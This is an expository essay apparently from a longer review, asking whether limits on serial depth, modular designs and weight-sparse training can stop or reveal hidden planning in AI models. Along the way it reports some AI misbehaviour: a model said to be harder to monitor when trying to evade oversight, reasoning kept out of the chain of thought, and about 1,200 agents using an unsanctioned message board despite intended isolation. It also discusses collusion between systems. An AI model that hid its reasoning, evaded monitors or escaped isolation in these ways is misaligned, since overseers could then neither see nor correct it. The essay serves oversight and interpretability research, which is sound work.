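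The measure can also count harmless steps. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 61 layers, and each layer rescales a set of numbers twice. Each rescaling is repetitive and adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But it involves only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so it can't do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their definition.

### A model that revises its whole text

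DiffusionGemma, a Google model, shows how much can depend on whether a point is readable. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends likely tokens.

If people can't read these lists, the unreadable path runs through all 48 revisions. Engels and colleagues calculate that the bound is then 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read the lists, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's. The larger figure is a worst case, because in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

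To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues removed every token with a probability of 3% or less from the blends. The model did just as well on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at the same place or nearby in the final text. This is good evidence that the lists mostly hold guesses at that text. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the design as high-depth, because the lists aren't text, and they expect methods for interpreting them to work less well on larger models.

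Readable snapshots also don't necessarily reveal the method that connects them. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining. Partway through, the model gave roughly equal probability to two versions of the sentence, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. The researchers compare this with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and drops the weaker ones. So far they have seen this behavior only where the candidates differ in spacing, not where they express different ideas.

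In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who read only the finished text would not see the digit that the calculation depended on.

### Would a limit on depth stop search?

Some planning seems to need many computation steps in a row. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities and may earn a reward. To choose the best first action, a planner has to compute how good the resulting situations are, which depends on the best actions there, and so on.

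Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 study of this problem by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis to argue that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Under widely believed but unproven conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size can solve the problem in general if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Even if the conjectures are true, the result describes the hardest cases as problems keep growing, and an engineer can't use it to work out which plans would fit into 5,160 steps.

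Other searches need very little depth. Suppose the robot's route module compares 1,000 candidate routes of eight corridors each. Adding the eight lengths in each route takes three levels of gates. Finding the smallest of the 1,000 totals takes ten more, because each gate compares two numbers. The whole search takes 13 levels, plus a few to keep track of which route is shortest, while one layer of the 60-layer model has a depth of 86. Comparing a million routes would take only ten more levels, although it would need far more gates.

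The networks that researchers have found planning differ in how much depth they need. The Sokoban network extends its paths one square at a time, so a strict limit on depth would shorten its plans. In the small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained, stretches of path could double in length with each layer. The chess network Leela looks several moves ahead in one pass through 15 layers.

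A low bound partly supports the prevention claim, but only for searches whose steps must run in sequence. It helps make longer searches of this kind visible rather than preventing them, because the model has to continue them in text. A shallow search that compares many candidates at once can stay completely hidden.

Adding readable points could help prevent longer hidden searches inside a network. If engineers divided the 60-layer model into three modules of equal depth with readable interfaces, the opaque serial depth would fall to about 1,720. They would first have to stop the modules from passing hidden codes through the interfaces, because such a code would let an opaque computation continue from one module to the next.

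### What a model can do without writing

Depth is an estimate of what a design allows, so it is worth comparing with what models can do when they write no reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT time horizon* (2026) describes tests of this on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026. The tests cover 37 sets of problems, and in 31 of them the model has to answer in a single token.

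The researchers wanted to find Astra's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that Astra gets right half the time. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the task sets, so the suite had too few hard problems to determine the value. The single-token results gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with a very large margin of error. The researchers then added ten imaginary task sets, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

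The horizon estimate depends heavily on the imaginary failures. One commenter objected that nothing in the data rules out a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. A single horizon also hides large differences between types of puzzle. Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles but only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic clues.

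A time horizon also doesn't measure how many steps a model takes, since the model may recall in one step what a person needs ten minutes to work out. An experiment with filler text suggests how much a model can compute in parallel. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, though the numbers contained no information about the problems. They probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, since in a standard transformer they would add almost nothing to the depth of a pass.

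### The dispute over Astra's design

Just before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model uses looped layers. Kahn (2026) presents the looping as fact in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI has not published the design, and Sheffield and colleagues treat the looping as unconfirmed.

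OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September, according to TNW (2026). In the statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he measured depth the same way as Sheffield and colleagues, this rules out a long latent chain of thought, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands.

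The statement doesn't rule out a loop. Sheffield and colleagues think the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. OpenAI has also never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't turn the statement into a number. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a model whose design is public.

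Looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do. As Sebastian Raschka points out, a looped model still writes a chain of thought, though it may need to write less. Kahn's claim that the model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore too strong. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

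One outside test suggests that Astra can do unusually long calculations without writing out the steps. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) describes giving OpenAI's models a series of sums in which each line depends on earlier ones. With no written reasoning, Astra reached a 50% success rate on series about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could handle, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Hidden values passing from token to token would easily explain this, but so could better training that taught the model to use the same depth more efficiently, and the post says the result proves nothing on its own.

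Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and TNW reports that this was especially so when the model tried to evade oversight. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) attributes the decline in monitorability partly to a greater ability to work without a chain of thought and partly to greater control over what the chain of thought contains. Pachocki also expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable, for reasons he says don't depend on changes in architecture. Measuring opaque serial depth would not detect a model that can reason in text but has learned to leave out the revealing parts.

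## Can modules search together when none of them searches alone?

Dividing a network into modules with readable interfaces limits how much hidden computation fits into each module. The modules may still search together, because a search is made of simple steps that different modules can perform.

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers replace its route module with three smaller ones: a proposer, a scorer and a memory. The proposer reads the list of positions and a random number, and outputs one possible route. The scorer reads a route and outputs a score, which is higher for routes that would deliver the parcel sooner. The memory holds the best route so far and its score, and replaces both whenever a new route scores higher. After a fixed number of rounds, the memory passes the first point on its route to the motor module.

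The proposer compares nothing, the scorer handles one route at a time, and the memory compares two numbers, whatever they measure. But the loop through all three generates candidates and picks one that scores high on an objective, so it is a search. An auditor who inspected the modules one by one could approve each of them and miss the search. This is a practical reason for the warning from Hubinger and colleagues that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained model.

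Ordinary software contains many such loops, including the hand-written search that normally accompanies Leela's network. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes another in a passage that the writer Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one.

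Engineers wrote those loops to search. The search would be learned if engineers connected modules in a loop for another reason, such as letting them correct each other's mistakes, and training then gave the modules these roles.

A search across modules could be easier to inspect than the one in the Sokoban network, where the evaluation is mixed in with the candidates. An auditor could read each proposed route as it crossed the interface. She could also run the scorer alone through the test in which the bay and the charger are far apart. But these checks work only if each module performs only its assigned role and the messages contain no hidden information.

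### A narrow interface limits the rate

The modules can search together even if the interface between them is very narrow, as long as they use it often enough. By the measure Hubinger and colleagues use, keeping the best of 1,024 random routes applies 10 bits of selection. If the scorer receives the stored route along with each new one, it can reply with a single bit indicating which is faster, instead of a score.

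Searching by random proposals is slow because each extra bit of selection doubles the number of routes to try. The modules can search much faster if each reply rules out half of the remaining options. Suppose a journey has 20 sections, and in each the robot can take the left or the right aisle, which gives 1,048,576 possible routes. The proposer starts with any route and changes one aisle at a time, and the scorer replies with one bit after each change. Twenty replies are enough to choose the aisle for every section.

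| Method | Rounds | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Best of random routes | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Best of random routes | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Each reply rules out half | 20 | 20 bits |

The fast method works here because the time in one section doesn't depend on the aisle chosen in another. If the left aisle in one section led only to the right aisle in the next, the method could get stuck on a mediocre route because it changes one aisle at a time. The modules would then need more rounds, or a proposer that had learned which changes to try together.

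The general limit is simple. In n rounds with b bits per reply, the scorer can send at most 2^(nb) different series of replies, so:

$$\text{selection from the replies} \le n \times b \ \text{bits}$$

Halving the width of the interface therefore only doubles the number of rounds a search needs. An interface that carries ten one-bit replies a second can still pass 36,000 bits an hour. A tight limit per second may still matter for a robot that must choose within a tenth of a second, but it does little to constrain a system that can plan overnight.

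To limit the total, engineers have to cap the number of rounds and clear the memory between decisions. Even then, the loop may run through the warehouse. The route module's output moves the robot, the cameras record its new position, and the perception module passes that position on. The robot's position therefore stores some information about earlier decisions, even if no connection runs backwards between the modules. A search through this loop would be slow, and people could see the robot driving back and forth.

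### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that combining bounded parts is a good way to build very capable AI. In his model, comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a limited task with limited resources. Together they can do whatever a single general system could, including developing new services.

Drexler openly includes loops like the robot's, for example in a service that designs machines. Some components turn a client's request into a technical specification, others generate, simulate and score candidate designs, and a shared library stores the results for later jobs. He points out that no component has the task of improving itself or optimizing the state of the world. The system still runs a search, but its objective is a good design within a budget. Drexler's claim is therefore weaker than the prevention claim, since he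 is trying to rule out open-ended goals, not search.

He gives several reasons to think that such a system won't turn into one agent with one goal. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one, and services can compete or criticise each other's proposals. A client can also consult one service without its rival, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent. Abilities that aren't needed for a task also use up computing power, so developers who count resource use against their systems will tend to remove them.

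Drexler also argues that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code it uses. This is a strong reply to worries about hidden codes, but only when the whole system lacks the information. The robot's cameras show the charger, so leaving it off the perception module's list hides the charger from the route module only if the list doesn't reveal it in some other way.

He also expects collusion, in which several AI systems coordinate to deceive people, to be easier for a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can all observe each other's actions. It should be harder for many different systems that make one decision each, keep no memory and know little about each other's circumstances. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated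 over an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Those agents were already capable alone, so the case is evidence about isolation, not about whether modules can do together what none can do alone.

Preventing collusion wouldn't prevent a search across modules, because the robot's proposer and scorer can search together just by doing their jobs in a loop, without an agreement or shared plan. Drexler's remedy for collusion, in which several systems propose answers and several others criticise them, is also a loop that generates and selects candidates.

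Drexler acknowledges that the problem is open. He writes that people could combine services into a complete agent, and that connected services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour. He asks for more research on the conditions that would avoid this.

### Open agencies

In a later essay, Drexler adapted the idea to large language models, which have much broader abilities than the services he first described. He calls the result an open agency. People supply a goal as a prompt, and generative models produce many different plans. Separate critics help people choose one. Other systems then carry out that plan in small steps, and others monitor the results.

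Drexler's essay specifies the roles but not which systems fill them. He says that dividing the labour doesn't mean dividing the competence, and that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. Building a system as an open agency therefore doesn't guarantee that its parts don't search. A language model that proposes plans might have compared a hundred of them internally first.

The design is meant to make plans explicit. One system has to write a plan that another can carry out, so the plan can't exist only as activations, and critics can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Drexler adds, with caveats, that people may be able to read these plans too. He recommends the arrangement for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, including driving, so he might well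 not divide the warehouse robot into separate systems.

### Would competition put the agent back together?

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objects that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, and also hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a single agent. He accepts that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubts that this arrangement would last.

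Ngo argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how separate services would share that work. He accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it communicates. Networks that learn these things for themselves already performed better in 2019, he argues, because people don't know the best internal divisions. If a service can be any part that does useful computation, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and the whole is as dangerous as any other agent.

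Ngo's other main objection concerns the overseer, the system that combines the modules. To assemble services for new tasks, the overseer needs a broad understanding of the world, and it may have to run for a long time to monitor complicated plans. If it has its own goal, it can use all the services to pursue that goal. The router in the toy model poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would also consist of bounded services, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

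Drexler argues that broad systems are more competitive when they draw on skills trained separately and in depth. For example, children rarely chase balls onto roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system benefits from a model of human behaviour trained on more than driving. However, the language models in his later essay are closer to what Ngo expected than a collection of narrow services is, because one network serves many purposes.

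Gwern argues that companies have an economic reason to replace "tool" AIs, which only advise people, with "agent" AIs, which act. If a person accounts for half the delay in every decision, an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. In chess competitions for teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, but around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move. Companies will therefore also have a reason to remove the people who connect one service to the next. Ngo makes the same prediction about a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, and reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

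Drexler replies that speed matters much less in strategy than in tactics. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a choice of excellent options, and people can approve in advance a strategy that allows fast responses. In the warehouse, a manager might choose which destinations are allowed and leave the individual routes to the robot. The manager would then control the objective, but the modules would still run the search.

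Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on each problem. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a system asked for the best plan may count itself among the available resources, in which case the best plan may be to let it act. Even if no module has the goal of acting, a loop that searches widely enough could find and select such a plan if the scorer rates plans only by how well they achieve the system's goal.

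These arguments are mostly about incentives, so they can't show that a particular modular system will become an agent. But they show that examining the wiring diagram at release isn't enough, since the owners can later remove a human check, add a memory or let the modules run for more rounds.

### Joint and separate training

If engineers train all the modules together, as they do with the warehouse robot, each module adapts to the others. Let θ be the weights of the proposer, m the message it sends and L the error of the whole system. Gradient descent calculates:

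$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is how much a tiny change in the message would affect the final error, and the second is how much the weights affect the message. The first depends on the weights of every module that uses the message, so training changes the proposer to suit the scorer and the scorer to suit the proposer. If a loop through both delivers more parcels, training can strengthen it by changing both modules. Nothing in L requires the scorer's number to represent delivery time, so it could come to represent closeness to the charger.

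When modules are trained separately, each has its own error. The engineers might train the proposer to produce routes that the robot can drive and the scorer to predict how long a route takes. The proposer's gradient then no longer depends on the scorer's weights, so training can't adapt one to the other or create a private code between them. But if someone connects the two in a loop with a memory, they will search as soon as they run. Separate training doesn't prevent this search, though it makes the search's objective easier to know in advance.

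Modules can still adapt to each other during training when gradients are blocked at the interface. Rounding a message blocks ordinary gradients, because a tiny change in the original value usually leaves the rounded value the same. But if the engineers reward every module for each delivered parcel, reinforcement learning can still fit the modules to each other. Choosing among finished modules has a similar effect. With ten versions of each of the three modules, there are 1,000 combinations, and keeping the one that delivers the most parcels applies about 10 bits of selection to the whole system. That is very little compared with gradient descent, but it adds up if the engineers repeat it with every update.

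Experiments suggest that jointly trained modules are unlikely to divide neatly into proposer, scorer and memory on their own. Subramanian and colleagues' modules took over each other's jobs, and Béna and Goodman's modules specialised clearly only when they were almost unconnected. A search that formed under joint training might therefore be spread across the interfaces and be harder to read than the robot's.

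Those experiments measured which module did which job, but didn't test whether modules searched together. The recurrent Sokoban network is more relevant because training all its layers together produced a planner made of simple local rules, although its layers had no narrow interfaces.

Researchers could test this directly by training three small networks to play Sokoban, together in one version and separately in another, with the scorer limited to one-bit replies. They would then vary the number of rounds before each move. If the networks solved more levels with more rounds, and lost that gain when random bits replaced the scorer's replies, they would be using the loop to choose moves. The researchers could then look for rival plans in the messages, and probe each network alone to check that no single network was already doing the search.

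## Can a network be trained so that people can read its computation?

An auditor who suspects that several modules are searching together has to follow the computation inside them as well as the messages between them. This is very hard in an ordinary network, so some researchers try to train networks whose computation people can follow. The most detailed example is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues published in November 2025.

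### Removing weights during training

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with eight layers, to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step updated all the weights, the software kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one entry in a thousand remained. The researchers also limited the activations, though less strictly, allowing about a quarter of them to be nonzero.

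A weight set to zero can return, because training still calculates an update for every weight. It returns if its update is large enough to displace one of the nonzero weights.

The networks don't start out sparse either. At first every weight can be nonzero, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. This process, called annealing, helped the networks learn considerably better. It also weakens the argument that sparse wiring makes it harder for training to produce a search, because these networks have many more connections early in training. A search could develop then and survive in a more compact form, although nobody has tested this.

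Sparsity can also come from penalties or from other ways of analysing a network. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project, explains that setting weights to exactly zero is appealing because researchers can then be certain that the parts of the network interact sparsely. The team sees having to train a special model as a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

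### Finding a circuit by pruning

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable contains a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the job. The circuit's nodes are very fine-grained: a node can be one neuron, or one of the channels through which a component reads or writes. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node gets a switch, and switching it off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, which is called mean ablation. A separate round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise:

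$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

Here L_task is the task error, k is the number of nodes still switched on, and λ is the penalty for each node kept. The usual target was an error of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues then pruned a dense model that predicted ordinary code about as well as the sparse one. At the same accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Making the sparse networks wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their predictions and shrank their circuits. However, the researchers haven't managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training sparse networks takes far more computing power than training dense networks of similar ability.

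### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it raises the probability of the matching mark.

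The bracket counter has to close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside another list with two. It works in three steps:

1. The numbers that represent an opening bracket mark it as one.
2. An attention head attends equally to all the preceding text and averages these marks. The average serves as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
3. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and calls for two closing brackets only if the average is high enough.

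Because of this averaging, the network can mistake a long nested list for a simple one, as the researchers predicted. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly treats the list as nested. With the same two brackets among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the network wrongly treats the list as simple. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

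The researchers also used the circuit to predict the opposite error. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should raise the average, and such a comment did make the network close a simple list with two brackets. These predictions are the best evidence that the researchers understood the network, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

The third circuit they studied tracks the type of a variable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

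Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually find such circuits by following edges through the network, without choosing a task first. They therefore counted every edge connecting each circuit's main parts to the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
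| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

The quote circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, and the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found it without the task, but they doubt this for the other two circuits. The count for the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, with another 1,217 edges, that the researchers dropped to simplify the description.

They chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. Even in the quote circuit, some nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training text. In the harder tasks, a single concept is often spread over several polysemantic nodes, which also do other jobs, though there are fewer of these than in dense networks. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. One node in the bracket counter has three levels of activation, for text outside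 a list, inside one list, and inside two nested lists.

### Does pruning find the circuit the network uses?

A small circuit can do a task differently from the complete network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks, with mixed results on a third. The circuits also looked easy to understand.

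Drori then tried a nonsense task. In the original task, the network had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason for the network to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size is some warning, but a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit could easily think it was genuine.

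Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned the network using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the complete network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it couldn't have been relying on the opposite-gender method. But many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in those cases.

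Drori mostly set the removed nodes to zero, which produced smaller circuits than setting them to their averages (mean ablation). Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but it left about 100 nodes for the task with "he" and "she". A commenter on the post explained that pruning can mislead because, with enough nodes to choose from, it can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter suggested removing random sets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or sets chosen to cause the most damage, because a faithful circuit should keep working in every case.

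Drori points out that these results cast doubt on the pruning method more than on sparse training. The bracket counter is also better supported than most pruned circuits, since predictions based on it held in the complete network. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain. To confirm it, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a pruning method that they know finds faithful circuits.

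### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied when individual nonzero weights matter, without using pruning. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places in a large body of text where the network's predictions changed most, and gave those places to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

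To test a rule f, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule said it mattered:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

CE is the network's prediction error. CE_0 is the error of the intact network, CE_∅ is the error with the weight deleted everywhere, and CE_f is the error with the weight present only where the rule holds. If deleting the weight everywhere raises the error by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule holds cuts that increase to 0.002, recovery is 80%.

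The researchers also ran the opposite test, restoring the weight only where the rule didn't hold. To pass, a rule needed recovery of at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second. It also had to hold for no more than half of the text, because a rule that always holds would give full recovery without explaining anything.

They checked each rule on fresh text, first on one sample and then on ten. To pass the stricter ten-sample test, a rule needed a good average that was unlikely to be due to chance.

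| Model | Weights that passed on one sample | Weights that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

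A single weight can be more specific than a neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers in general and has nine nonzero input weights. Different ones of these weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits.

Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most rules depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, and none depends on a broader context, such as being inside an unfinished string. A weight used in a search might matter only when a second route scores better than the first, and the method would probably classify it as unexplained.

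### Starting from an existing model

Special training is much less useful for safety if it can explain only special models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with an ordinary trained network and rewrite its matrices. They approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For a list of activations h, this gives:

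$$hW \approx \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}$$

Each term in the sum is a unit that researchers can switch off separately. It uses one column of A to combine a few input values into a single number, then uses one row of B to add multiples of that number to a few outputs. The software chooses A and B to reproduce the original outputs on sample text while limiting how many of their entries are nonzero.

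For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of sample text were enough to get a close match, while rival methods needed about a million. The resulting circuits also needed fewer connections to do the same tasks. Yan and colleagues found the same advantage when they replaced single matrices in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also split the GPT-2 matrix into dense factors that reproduced it exactly, but these needed more connections. The advantage therefore comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

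The most ambitious test replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated, and the prediction error reached 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights. The whole procedure used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch. Removing the decomposed model's circuits hurt its performance on all four tasks, while removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance on two of them.

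This doesn't show that decomposition can replace Gao and colleagues' training method. Both models in the comparison were only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for the sparsest Python models, and the model trained from scratch had no limit on its activations. The units also aren't always easy to interpret. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit that compares numbers, and they linked four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit works independently or has a single meaning.

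Existing models may also be more readable than much of this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features they usually train extra networks to find. Sparse circuits can still be complicated. But if the result holds up, training a network to be readable has less of an advantage than comparisons with raw neurons once suggested.

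### What a bridge would have to show

Gao and colleagues also propose studying a dense model by training a sparse model alongside it and connecting the two with bridges. Before each attention or feedforward part, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, or the reverse. Training rewards accurate translations. It also uses mixed runs, in which one model computes the first few parts, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes. A mixed run's output should match the dense model's own output.

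A four-layer transformer has eight such parts, which allows 256 mixtures of the two models. Training covers only mixtures with a single switch, because covering all of them would take a lot of compute.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, the model had to close a string that the code had opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark to the value it has for a single quotation mark, then sent that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second task, they changed a signal that helps determine whether a line ends in a colon, and the dense model responded in the expected direction, though less strongly.

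These edits show that the bridge can translate two features well enough to influence the dense model, but not that both models compute the answer the same way. The dense model might contain another mechanism that the sparse one lacks, and a bridge could lose information about it when translating.

This is the main gap for an auditor. If the sparse model contains no search, she needs evidence that the dense model doesn't either. She could start by checking that the behaviour she cares about never changes when she removes the part of the dense model's activations that the bridge fails to translate. If the sparse model contains a search, blocking one of its candidate routes should make the dense model switch routes too, including on problems that were in neither model's training data. Using the sparse model to predict a new failure of the dense one, as with the long lists, would be stronger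 evidence than a successful edit.

### Other readable language models

Some designs make a different part of the computation readable. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), by Dan Friedman and colleagues, trains transformers to form circuits that resemble programs in RASP, a programming language based on the operations of a transformer. An earlier tool, Tracr, does the reverse and turns a RASP program into weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that Tracr's networks are readable because of how the tool builds them, not because of anything they learned. A program that compares candidates would still be a search, but an engineer could find it by reading the code.

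*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that has, for each word, usually 16 lists of numbers called sense vectors. For the word "science", one is associated with "fiction" and another with "replication". The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far. Because the vectors stay the same in every context, editing one has a predictable effect. When the researchers edited the vectors for "MacBook" to associate it with the company HP, the model began to write about HP's laptops.

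However, an ordinary transformer computes the weights in that sum from the context. In the largest model, this transformer has 124 million of the 170 million parameters. A search could run there, and an auditor who read only the sense vectors would see which words it made more likely but couldn't see how it selected them.

*Codebook Features* (2023) describes replacing the output of an attention head or feedforward block with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. A head limited to one vector from a list of 1,024 could pass on only 10 bits at a time, and people could study each vector separately. This limits the spare digits that cause leakage in concept bottleneck models. But the residual stream still adds up the outputs of many heads and blocks, so a search could use many small messages.

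The largest of these designs is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. A layer between the transformer and the output represents these concepts. The model's score for each possible token is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder they don't explain.

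The company reports that, by its own measurements, larger versions of the model predicted concepts better and relied less on the remainder. An exact sum doesn't guarantee accurate labels, however. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a value labelled "sports" could also contain information about gender, and say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The transformer below the concept layer could compare many plans and pass on only the result. The layer might then show that an answer concerns warehouses and deliveries without showing how the model chose a route.

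### From counting brackets to finding a search

When Gao and colleagues announced their work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to larger circuits. His example was the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Size is only part of the difficulty, because the bracket counter also does no search. It calculates one number and compares it with a threshold, without holding two possible answers and predicting where each would lead. Reading it correctly is therefore weak evidence that anyone could recognise a circuit that does search.

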